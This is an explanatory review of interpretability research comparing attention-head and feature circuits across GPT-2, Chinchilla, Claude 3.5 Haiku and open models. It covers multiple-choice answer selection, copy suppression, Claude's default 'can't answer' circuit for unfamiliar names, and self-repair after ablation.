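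To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to know the answer and give the matching letter. On the full test, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the level of guessing. The smaller versions also failed on artificial questions that only asked which option matched a given word, so their problem was not just a lack of knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that small models fail mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data. Whatever the reason, researchers could not have found this circuit in a model that cannot do the task.

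They ranked heads and MLP layers by how much each directly raised the logit of the right letter compared with the other letters. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question's answer.

Chinchilla has "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the label of the right option and copy it. One of them, head 62 in layer 40, has the largest direct effect of any head. Chinchilla's choice also depends on much less selective heads. Some attend about equally to all the labels, and others nearly always attend to the same letter, whatever the answer.

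The heads attend to the labels, not to the text of the options. The "B" in "(B) 1945" comes before "1945", and information in a transformer only flows forward, so the label cannot carry the information that 1945 is right. The researchers had thought the model might copy each label onto the text of its option and then attend to the right text, much as an induction head attends to a token that carries information about the one before.

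The choice has to come mostly from the query. Content gatherers attend from the final position to the text of the right option and move information from it to the final position. The best example is head 18 in layer 24, which has little direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because it changes where the correct-letter heads attend. Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from this study because the heads in their colour task play a similar role.

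To see where the choice is encoded, Lieberum and colleagues split each query $q$ and key $k$ into an average over many questions, marked $\mu$, and a part specific to the question and label, marked $\delta$:

$$q\cdot k = (q_\mu + q_\delta)\cdot(k_\mu + k_\delta)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The two with $k_\mu$ are the same for every label, so they cannot favour one over another. The term $q_\mu\cdot k_\delta$ would matter if the labels encoded whether their option was correct and the head used the same query every time to find the correct one. In Chinchilla, only $q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$ carried much information about which answer was right. The query specifies an option, such as the second one, and each key indicates which option its label belongs to.

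Three dimensions were enough to reproduce where the heads attended on these questions. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to represent an option partly by its place in the list and partly by the specific letters A to D.

### How Claude picks "B"

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answered "B". An attribution graph of the March 2025 type traced this answer back to the "B" label but did not show why Claude chose that label over the other two.

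The initial guess was that Claude copies the "B" forward onto "1945" and marks "1945" as correct. Heads at the final position would then find the mark and bring back the "B", leading later heads to attend to the "B" label itself.

Only a fairly small group of heads carried the edges into the answer, and their QK attributions support the middle part of this account. The important key-side features represented a correct answer. The query-side contributions came from a constant bias and from features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Because of the bias, these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the multiple-choice features strengthen this tendency when Claude has to choose an option.

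To test this, the researchers changed the "correct answer" features on the key side, for each option, from the start of its text up to the start of the next option's text. When they lowered the features on option B and raised them on A or C, Claude's choice moved with them. So the heads attend to the option with the "correct answer" features, even when that option is wrong.

The test does not show how the "B" reaches the tokens of its option, or how Claude marks the correct option. The graph suggests that the mark comes from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features from the question, but error nodes hid the rest of the computation.

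Claude seems to use the term that was uninformative in Chinchilla, since a constant query that responds to a mark on the key side is close to $q_\mu\cdot k_\delta$. The two models may still have more in common than this suggests. Chinchilla's heads attend to labels, which come before the option's text and so can't carry a mark about it, while the heads in Claude can read tokens that come after that text has begun. If Kamath and colleagues are right that later heads in Claude then attend to the "B" label, those heads would be doing what Chinchilla's correct-letter heads do. Nobody has published a test of that step, and the evidence from Claude covers one question, compared with more than a thousand for Chinchilla.

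Some open models also mark answer options in a way that affects the keys of attention heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that models answered correctly until the prompt included a passage arguing for a wrong option. In versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, a few "decision heads" in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in answers. The OV circuits of these heads copy whichever option the heads attend to, almost without mixing in the others. A single direction in the representations of the options largely controls where the heads attend. The persuasive passage shifts the options along this direction, so the heads attend to the wrong option and copy it as accurately as they had copied the right one.

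Claude's "correct answer" feature could mark the option Claude is about to give, whether or not it is right. Sun and colleagues found that the mark works this way in the open models. Questions that Claude gets right can't show which one the feature marks, because the true answer and the chosen one are the same.

### The answer-selection head on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues looked at what one of these heads in Claude does on ordinary text. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions, as one would expect, since such questions make up little of the data.

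The OV circuit always copied content stored at the token the head attended to. The QK circuit was harder to describe. Its key side responded to features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and its query side responded to features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, in a function that classifies sentiment, and in a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers conclude that the head generally helps Claude repeat earlier content by identifying what Claude is about to mention.

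The three examples involved entirely different features, so the head might instead have several jobs that merely look alike. To check, Luger and colleagues took the "correct answer" feature and searched for other features that the head's key matrix $W_K$ sends in almost the same direction. For two such features $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u, v)\approx 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \cos(W_K u,\, W_K v)\ \text{is high}$$

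so features that are unrelated in the residual stream look alike to this head, and a query that matches one will tend to match the other. The closest features were also about relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. The query side gave a similar result.

The researchers' best guess is that the head has one function, but they are not fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples, and their description of that function is too vague to test against every text.

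The result also suggests that GPT-2's head 9.9 could be a general head for repeating relevant content, with the prompt determining what counts as relevant. The head copies names in one task (Wang et al.) and letters in another (García-Carrasco et al.), and each study named it after the content it moved. Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, so neither could show whether the head is more general.

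### What stays the same across tasks

The function clearly recurs in Claude, which moves a label from the prompt to its answer, and steering confirms that the mark affects which label it moves. The basic algorithm recurs too, since a QK circuit finds a marked source and an OV circuit copies what is there. What varies is the mark, and whether the information that decides between candidates reaches the head through its query or its keys:

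| Task | Model | What guides the movers | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small and medium | the repeated name to avoid | query |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | the object in the question | query |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | the last letter written and the word's position | query and key |
| Multiple choice | Chinchilla | which option is right | query |
| Multiple choice | Claude 3.5 Haiku | a "correct answer" mark | key |
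| Multiple choice under persuasion | four open model families | a mark on the option to give | key |

The two GPT-2 medium rows cover the same model and largely the same mover heads, so their different marks don't imply different heads. The table also doesn't show a trend with size, because Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2 and still decides by the query. The wording of the prompt probably matters more. In IOI, the sentence reveals which name to avoid only after both names have appeared, so the model cannot mark "Mary" as the answer when it first reads the name. A multiple-choice prompt puts the question first, so the model can judge each option as it reads it.

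In every case, a small group of attention heads moves the answer. In Claude, the evidence that a head copies in general comes from a few examples of a single head, whereas Wang and colleagues checked the weights of each of GPT-2 small's name mover heads on a list of names.

### How early the information arrives

The IOI circuit's name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of a model whose last layer is 11, and the letter movers are in layers 8 to 11. García-Carrasco and colleagues patched the residual stream one layer at a time and found that information about the next letter begins to move at layer 8 from its word to the final position, which leaves few layers to process it further.

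Lindsey and colleagues often saw a different pattern in Claude, where their pruned graphs tend to have features in all layers at the final position but only in early layers at earlier positions. They take this to mean that the model fetches information early and then does much of its computation at the final position.

The shape of the graph is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it shows where the model computed each feature but not which layer's head moved it. A feature from layer 3 can have an edge to the output that passes through a head in any later layer. A graph of GPT-2 small doing IOI might look much the same, because the name is already available at "Mary" after the first MLP layer. Its feature would appear early in the graph, even though the name movers do not copy it until layer 9. Cross-layer transcoders also make features appear earlier, because they merge features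 that recur across layers into a single early one.

The positions of known heads are better evidence. Chinchilla's strongest correct-letter head is in layer 40 of 80. The decision heads in the open models are in the middle layers, and Luger and colleagues describe Claude's answer-selection head as being there too. In GPT-2 medium, the main movers for names and colours are in layers 15 to 19 of 24.

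However, these heads do different tasks. *Test, then Route* (2026) looked for IOI movers in Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, and three of the ten strongest were in layers 23, 26 and 29. So at least one newer model has late movers for indirect objects, and Claude may too. Researchers could settle this for a given prompt by using Kamath and colleagues' head loadings to find which layers contain the heads that carry the answer.

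### Information stored on punctuation

Movers sometimes fetch information from somewhere other than the words that first supplied it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models collect the sentiment of a phrase on a nearby neutral token, such as a comma, and read it from there later. The researchers call this the summarization motif.

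When GPT-2 small completes short film reviews that end "Conclusion: This movie is", some attention heads attend directly from the final token to the words expressing an opinion. Others, including heads 7.1 and 7.5, first write the sentiment to the position of the last "movie", and heads in later layers read it from there.

The researchers ran a harder test on Pythia-2.8b, an open model, using stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to say how one of them felt about an invitation. They held attention fixed and patched in values from a version of the story with the preferences reversed. Patching the preference phrases without their commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the words before them.

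Storage on punctuation mattered more as the distance grew. Changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases when nothing was added after the two preferences, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each preference.

The motif also appears in ordinary writing. Tigges and colleagues selected film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the model's sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop, although the researchers had not specifically picked reviews whose commas came at the end of an opinion.

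In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found important information on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests are often active on the newlines between the user's request and Claude's reply, and Claude holds candidate rhymes on the newline before a line of verse. The function therefore recurs, but Lindsey and colleagues only report seeing it in several graphs. Unlike Tigges and colleagues, they did not measure how much of a task depends on punctuation, so we can't say whether Claude relies on it more or less than smaller models do.

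### Indirect objects in newer models

Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues include an indirect-object sentence among their published examples from Claude, and nobody else appears to have published such a graph for a production model, so the most direct comparison is still missing. Ge and colleagues' feature-by-feature account of IOI describes GPT-2 small.

Results from open models do not yet show a clear copy of the GPT-2 circuit. In Gemma-3-4B, *Test, then Route* found that the strongest IOI mover recovered only 0.27 of the change in logit difference between two versions of a sentence with the names' roles reversed. Three of the top ten heads had a copying score of zero, so they failed the basic test for a mover. This suggests that the effect is spread across many components, but *Test, then Route* treats its ranking of these heads as a weak signal.

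*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ranked heads in six Pythia and Qwen2.5 models by how much ablating them harmed performance on IOI. In the Pythia models, the top five were spread over several layers. In the two larger Qwen models, all five were in layer 0. This kind of ranking shows which heads the model needs but not which ones copy the answer, so the result doesn't mean that Qwen moves names in its first layer. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups, so ablating one shared set disables several heads at once, and damage in the first layer affects everything after it.

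*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most replicated task in its field. It still checks its methods against the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, because researchers have labelled that circuit head by head.

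## Suppressing candidates

A model often has to hold back a wrong answer to give the right one, and researchers use "suppression" for several ways of doing this. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads turn the name mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, while the negative name mover heads lower a name's score at the output. A model can also have a default response, such as "I don't know", that it switches off when it recognises a question's subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a fairly well-tested example of such a default response and a loose match for the negative name mover heads, but nobody has confirmed a counterpart to S-inhibition in it.

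### What head 10.7 does

Wang and colleagues saw heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary" but could only guess why. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, instead of on one task. They describe its main job as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
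2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" describes a head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, that suppresses copying in three steps. Earlier layers predict a token that already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance, and the head then lowers the token's probability. To see how common this is, the researchers ablated the head and sampled from the 5% of completions where it had mattered most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. All three steps were present in 80% of the sample. In one text about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the head kept GPT-2 from writing "Adobe" again where "passwords" belonged.

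The weights support the second and third steps. Let $W_E$ contain the embeddings of all tokens and $W_U$ the unembedding. GPT-2 small relies heavily on its first MLP layer to represent which token it is reading, so McDougall and colleagues used that layer's output, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, for the tokens the head attends to. They then computed two tables with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary:

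$$\text{OV table} = W_U\, W_O W_V\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E), \qquad \text{QK table} = W_U\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each entry in the OV table is how much attending to the column's token changes the logit of the row's token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same, should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the".

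The QK table gives the attention score when the model is predicting the row's token and the column's token appears earlier in the text. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal. Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed, this result alone doesn't show whether the head matches earlier tokens to the predicted token or to the current one. But the match was much weaker when the researchers put the current token on the query side instead of the predicted one, so the head responds to the token GPT-2 is about to predict.

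Copy suppression also explains how head 10.7 behaves in the IOI sentence. By the time the head acts at "to", movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written "Mary" into the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues broke down the head's query and found that these two movers contributed most to its attending to "Mary" more than "John". The term "negative name mover" therefore describes a case of copy suppression rather than a separate function.

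### How much of the head this explains

To put a number on their account, the researchers removed everything from the head's direct output except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that directly lowered the logit of the token attended to. If $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions after this, and $D_{\text{all}}$ the average change after ablating the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

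$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_{\text{all}}} = 76.9\%$$

Both changes are KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The account explained the largest share of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

The figure depends a good deal on the measure. The share was 82% when measured by the average change in the model's loss, but 45% when measured by the size of the change on each completion, whether it helped or hurt. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but the same procedure also gave more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, so a high score is less distinctive than it sounds.

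The procedure also takes the head's attention weights as given, once it has chosen which tokens to keep. In a harder test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from the predicted token's own direction in the residual stream, which explained only 25%. Adding related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. Something else in the query helps determine where the head attends, but they don't know what. In the IOI sentence, this unknown part was slightly more important than the prediction of "Mary".

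Some of the behavior that the simple account misses seems to be a looser form of the same suppression. When the token the head suppressed most was not the one it attended to, the two were usually closely related. For example, after "America's private prisons", the head suppressed "prison".

### Why a model would push against its own prediction

A head that lowers the scores of likely tokens can still help the model overall, because raising an already high probability reduces the loss very little. Going from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.01 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the probability of the true token may halve, which raises the loss by about 0.69. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than about 98.5% of the time.

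McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more confident, while the negative heads, most notably head 10.7, make them less confident. Head 10.7 also reduced the model's overconfidence, the gap between how confident it is and how often it is right. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that the negative movers hedge the model's predictions.

It doesn't show that training produced the head to lower the model's confidence. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early components may learn to copy too readily, and the head may exist to correct them. Lower confidence would then be a side effect. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which gives it a built-in tendency to repeat the current token. McDougall and colleagues considered whether a head might learn to cancel this tendency, but they still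 found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so that can't be the whole explanation. The head helped on average, but it was harmful on individual completions almost as often as it was useful.

In GPT-2 medium, the QK test identified two heads, both among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in IOI. McDougall and colleagues say they don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression outside GPT-2 small, so even within the GPT-2 family the algorithm is well established for only one head.

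### Features that push against "Austin"

In Claude's attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that are active just before a certain token but have strong negative weights to that token's logit. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", several features promote "Austin" while one of these late features suppresses it. A similar feature suppresses "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate Claude's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and don't know why the features are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

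Like head 10.7, these features act late in the model and lower the score of a likely answer. But in copy suppression, the head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token, and neither "Austin" nor "rabbit" occurs earlier in its prompt, so these features must be responding to something other than a copy of the word in the text.

| | Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small | Late features in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
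| Kind of component | attention head | MLP features |
| Active when | the model predicts a token that occurs earlier in the text | a certain token is likely to come next |
| Effect on that token | lowers its logit | lowers its logit |
| Evidence | weights, ablation and a large sample of text | weights and example texts |

GPT-2 contains a closer match among its MLP neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes suppression neurons, each of which lowers the probability of a group of related tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that these neurons are densest in the final layers of every model it examined, and that they outnumber the neurons that promote tokens in the last few layers. Claude's features are also in the final layers. The neurons are evidence that these features are not just a by-product of the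 transcoder, because researchers find the neurons without training an additional model.

There is still little evidence about the purpose of these late components. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* suggests that suppression neurons may calibrate confidence, remove features the model no longer needs, or rule out invalid tokens. Pythia's predictions sometimes become less certain in the last layers, which is consistent with suppression neurons reducing overconfidence. But GPT-2 medium also has neurons that change confidence without targeting any token. Forcing one of these to a high value greatly increases the scale by which the model divides its final vector, while the correct token keeps roughly the same rank. Because a model can become less confident in several ways, a drop in confidence alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it.

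The "rabbit" feature is another reason for doubt, because it promotes tokens like "ra" and "bit" while suppressing "rabbit". It might be helping to choose between two ways of splitting the same word into tokens, in which case it could have little effect on the model's confidence in the *word*. Lindsey and colleagues report these features' direct effects on the logits but not how Claude's predictions change without them. Ablating the features across a large body of text and measuring calibration, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7, would test the idea directly.

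Claude may also suppress candidates, but the mechanism in these examples is not copy suppression. Claude could have copy-suppression heads as well, but they would be hard to detect in the March 2025 graphs. On the "love" prompt, the edge from the earlier "love" to the "love" logit would be the sum of the contributions from all heads, so heads that copy the word and heads that suppress it would partly cancel. The head loadings that Kamath and colleagues introduced can separate the two, and a head with a strongly negative loading would be a good candidate for a copy-suppression head. Their published examples do not include a search for one.

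### A standing "can't answer" response

When asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him. When the same model is given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, outside a conversation format, it continues with "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable for a model that predicts text, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. Developers have to train an assistant not to guess, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude avoids guessing.

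In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport push Claude to name a sport, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features pushes it to apologise. The "can't answer" features are on by default because much of their input comes from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. They also get input from features for unfamiliar names, which respond to the separate tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names. Claude seems to treat any name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

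When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are weaker or completely off. Features for Michael Jordan activate features for known people and for questions with a known answer, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" features. A large enough negative input turns a feature off by pushing it below its threshold. For example, if the conversation format contributes 5 to a "can't answer" feature and the known-answer features contribute −4, the total is 1, so a feature with a threshold of 2 stays off.

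Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by steering:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | raise the known-answer and known-entity features | Claude names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | lower the known-answer features | Claude sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | raise the unknown-name features | no refusal |
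| A paper by Josh Batson | raise the known-answer features | Claude makes up a paper |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | strongly lower the known-answer and known-entity features | Claude eventually declines to answer |

Claude made a natural mistake on the Karpathy question, attributing to him a famous image recognition paper that he did not co-write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. Claude had apparently recognised the name and switched off its default without knowing any paper by him. With Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the known-answer features were active, and Claude said that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. The circuit thus seems to track whether a name is familiar, which usually accompanies knowing the answer but doesn't guarantee it.

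Raising the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, possibly because the features for Michael Jordan were still active and inhibiting the "can't answer" features. But the other tests also needed very strong steering compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The evidence is still better than for the late features, because steering changed the answer in both directions and the Karpathy example shows the same circuit failing in a way that makes sense. But the circuit does not count as a GPT-2 motif that reappeared, because nobody trained GPT-2 small to act as an assistant or decline questions, and none of the head-by-head studies describes a default of this kind. The nearest parallel, though a loose one, is the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. Without them, the circuit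 hardly favours one name over the other, so they also override what the model would otherwise do.

### Models that answer by default

Results from smaller open models suggest that the default may depend on how developers trained Claude. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked one such model, Gemma 2-2B-it, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 on, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish real subjects from invented ones using the model's internal activity.

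Galeone and colleagues also found a single feature that was active for 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often. This is a stronger negative result than the Jordan test, because the subjects were unfamiliar and no known-answer features should have blocked a refusal. They attribute the failure to the last stage of the model, where a tendency to copy the name in the question outweighs the signal that the name is unknown. Steering the model directly towards words that begin a refusal worked better. In Gemma, recognising an unfamiliar name and declining to answer appear to be separate steps that are only weakly linked.

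Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer, subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin something like "I don't know", and split this margin into contributions from each attention head and MLP layer. In all ten models, a small share of the components, about 5% in the median model, shaped the decision. Components that favour answering tended to come first, and those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to correct them. On average, the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the questions that had no answer.

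Making the components that favour answering ten times stronger almost eliminated needless refusals, but making the other group even a thousand times stronger barely reduced the number of unfounded answers.

That is close to the reverse of the circuit in Claude, which declines by default unless recognizing a known entity suppresses that response. The two findings might still be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing information, which may involve different mechanisms from questions about invented names. They also measured whole components, while Lindsey and colleagues traced features. A model could have a "can't answer" signal that is on by default but affects the logits mostly in late layers. But taken at face value, the results show the open models answering by default, so known-entity inhibition can't yet count as a general motif of large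 models.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The examples from Claude so far involve features inside MLP layers, but Luger and colleagues found suppression in an attention head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On ordinary text, the head attends mainly between places, people and teams, but the rule it follows was hard to see. For example, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets.

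This suggested that the head avoids pairs that belong together. In a sentence written to test the idea, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, more than to Modrić, who did. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that they are all in one country, although one is foreign. The head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city in 98% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

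The head's weights show how it does this. The researchers computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the averages so that only what was specific to each place remained. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is negative when two directions oppose each other:

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
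| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream, before the head's weights | +0.17 |

A country and its cities start out slightly similar, and the head's query and key matrices turn this similarity into a strong mismatch. The foreign city gets the most attention because the softmax divides up a fixed amount and the home cities have low scores, not because its own score is boosted. If the four home cities each score 2 points below the foreign one, the foreign city gets about 65% of the attention and each home city about 9%, ignoring all other tokens.

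On real text the pattern is much less consistent, and Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. Some of the texts that activate it most have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. In one case that at first seemed puzzling, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. This fit the pattern of linking two things that don't belong together, because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at that position.

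When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. But with the 51 other African countries, the median was only 0.27. A mismatch of countries therefore explains why the attention is so low with "Zambia", but it leaves much of the attention from "Ivory" unexplained.

The head shows that Claude's QK circuits can lower attention to one candidate and so shift it to another, which S-inhibition also requires. In GPT-2 small, the suppression comes from S-inhibition heads, which are separate from the mover heads they redirect, whereas in Claude's head it comes from how the head's own weights match countries with cities. Luger and colleagues describe where the head attends but not what later components do with the result, so nobody knows whether it helps Claude choose an answer. Kamath and colleagues' "discordance heads" also depend on a mismatch,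 attending when a stated property doesn't fit its object, and they don't redirect mover heads.

### Why lowered attention is hard to see

Suppression of a feature or a logit appears as a negative edge in an attribution graph, as long as researchers include the right features, but suppression of attention does not appear in the March 2025 graphs because they keep attention frozen. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this limit when they studied how Claude gives the opposite of "small" in French. The features for "opposite" clearly mattered, but their crucial effect on the features for "large" seemed to come from changing where heads attend, which the graph could not show. They call this a kind of counterexample to their own approach.

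The negative terms in QK attributions recover part of what freezing hides, but the method produces terms for every position a head could attend to. The IOI sentence has 14 tokens up to the final "to". With 100 active features at each token, a single head at "to" has 140,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory terms, so they have to look for them by hand.

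Researchers usually start from the strong edges in a graph, which makes suppression harder to find. If S-inhibition works, the movers attend little to "John", so the edge from "John" is weak and pruning may remove it. A researcher who follows the strong edge from "Mary" would see the terms that favour "Mary" but might never open the list for "John", which contains the negative terms. This mattered less in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads by patching. Kamath and colleagues note that the earlier work closest to theirs also took its IOI heads from that kind of manual analysis.

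HeadVis has a related limitation, in that Luger and colleagues examine one pair of positions at a time and so would miss anything that depends on competition between positions. They point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. They found the same-set head's rule only after writing sentences with several candidates side by side.

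The lack of a confirmed S-inhibition mechanism in Claude is therefore weak evidence that Claude doesn't have one. A direct test on an IOI sentence looks feasible with existing tools. Researchers could find the heads that carry "Mary" to the output, list the negative terms for "John", and remove the features behind those terms from these heads' queries, changing nothing else. If the heads then attended more to "John" and Claude's preference for "Mary" shrank, Claude would be using the same kind of redirection as GPT-2 small. If nothing changed, Claude might instead be lowering the score of "John" at the output, as Adhikari's two-head model does.

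## Parallel routes and backups

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads made up for almost all of the lost performance. This result is the main source of the idea that models have redundancy, meaning that another component can do the same job, sometimes only after damage. Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku also show several paths to one answer, but these are usually parallel mechanisms. They are different computations that run side by side in an undamaged model and support or oppose the same answer. The evidence for parallel mechanisms in Claude is much better than the evidence for redundancy, which is thin.

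### Removing a layer from Chinchilla

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. They took replacement outputs from 15 other prompts because using any single one gave noisy results.

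For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the answer's logit more than it had before. The other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

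Part of the compensation came instead from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the likeliest answer. They lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. This effect accounted for more of the response the deeper the ablated layer was, and for almost all of it at layer 23. No other component takes over the missing work, so this weaker suppression is not a backup. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small behaves similarly, since it has less to suppress when the name movers are ablated.

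In the middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 was ablated, its direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because of dropout. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout could have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

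### Removing one head at a time

Losing a whole attention layer is severe damage, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on general text. Their models included GPT-2 small and medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B, and for the GPT-2 and Pythia models they generally used a million tokens. They defined self-repair as

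$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many later-layer heads showed self-repair in all the model families, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect that showed no clear relation to what happened when the head was ablated.

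Some of the repair involved no change in any head or MLP. Just before the unembedding, a model divides its final vector by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the vector's length. The outputs of different components often point in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the vector. The model then divides by a smaller scale $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. When no later component can respond, the change in the logit is

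$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

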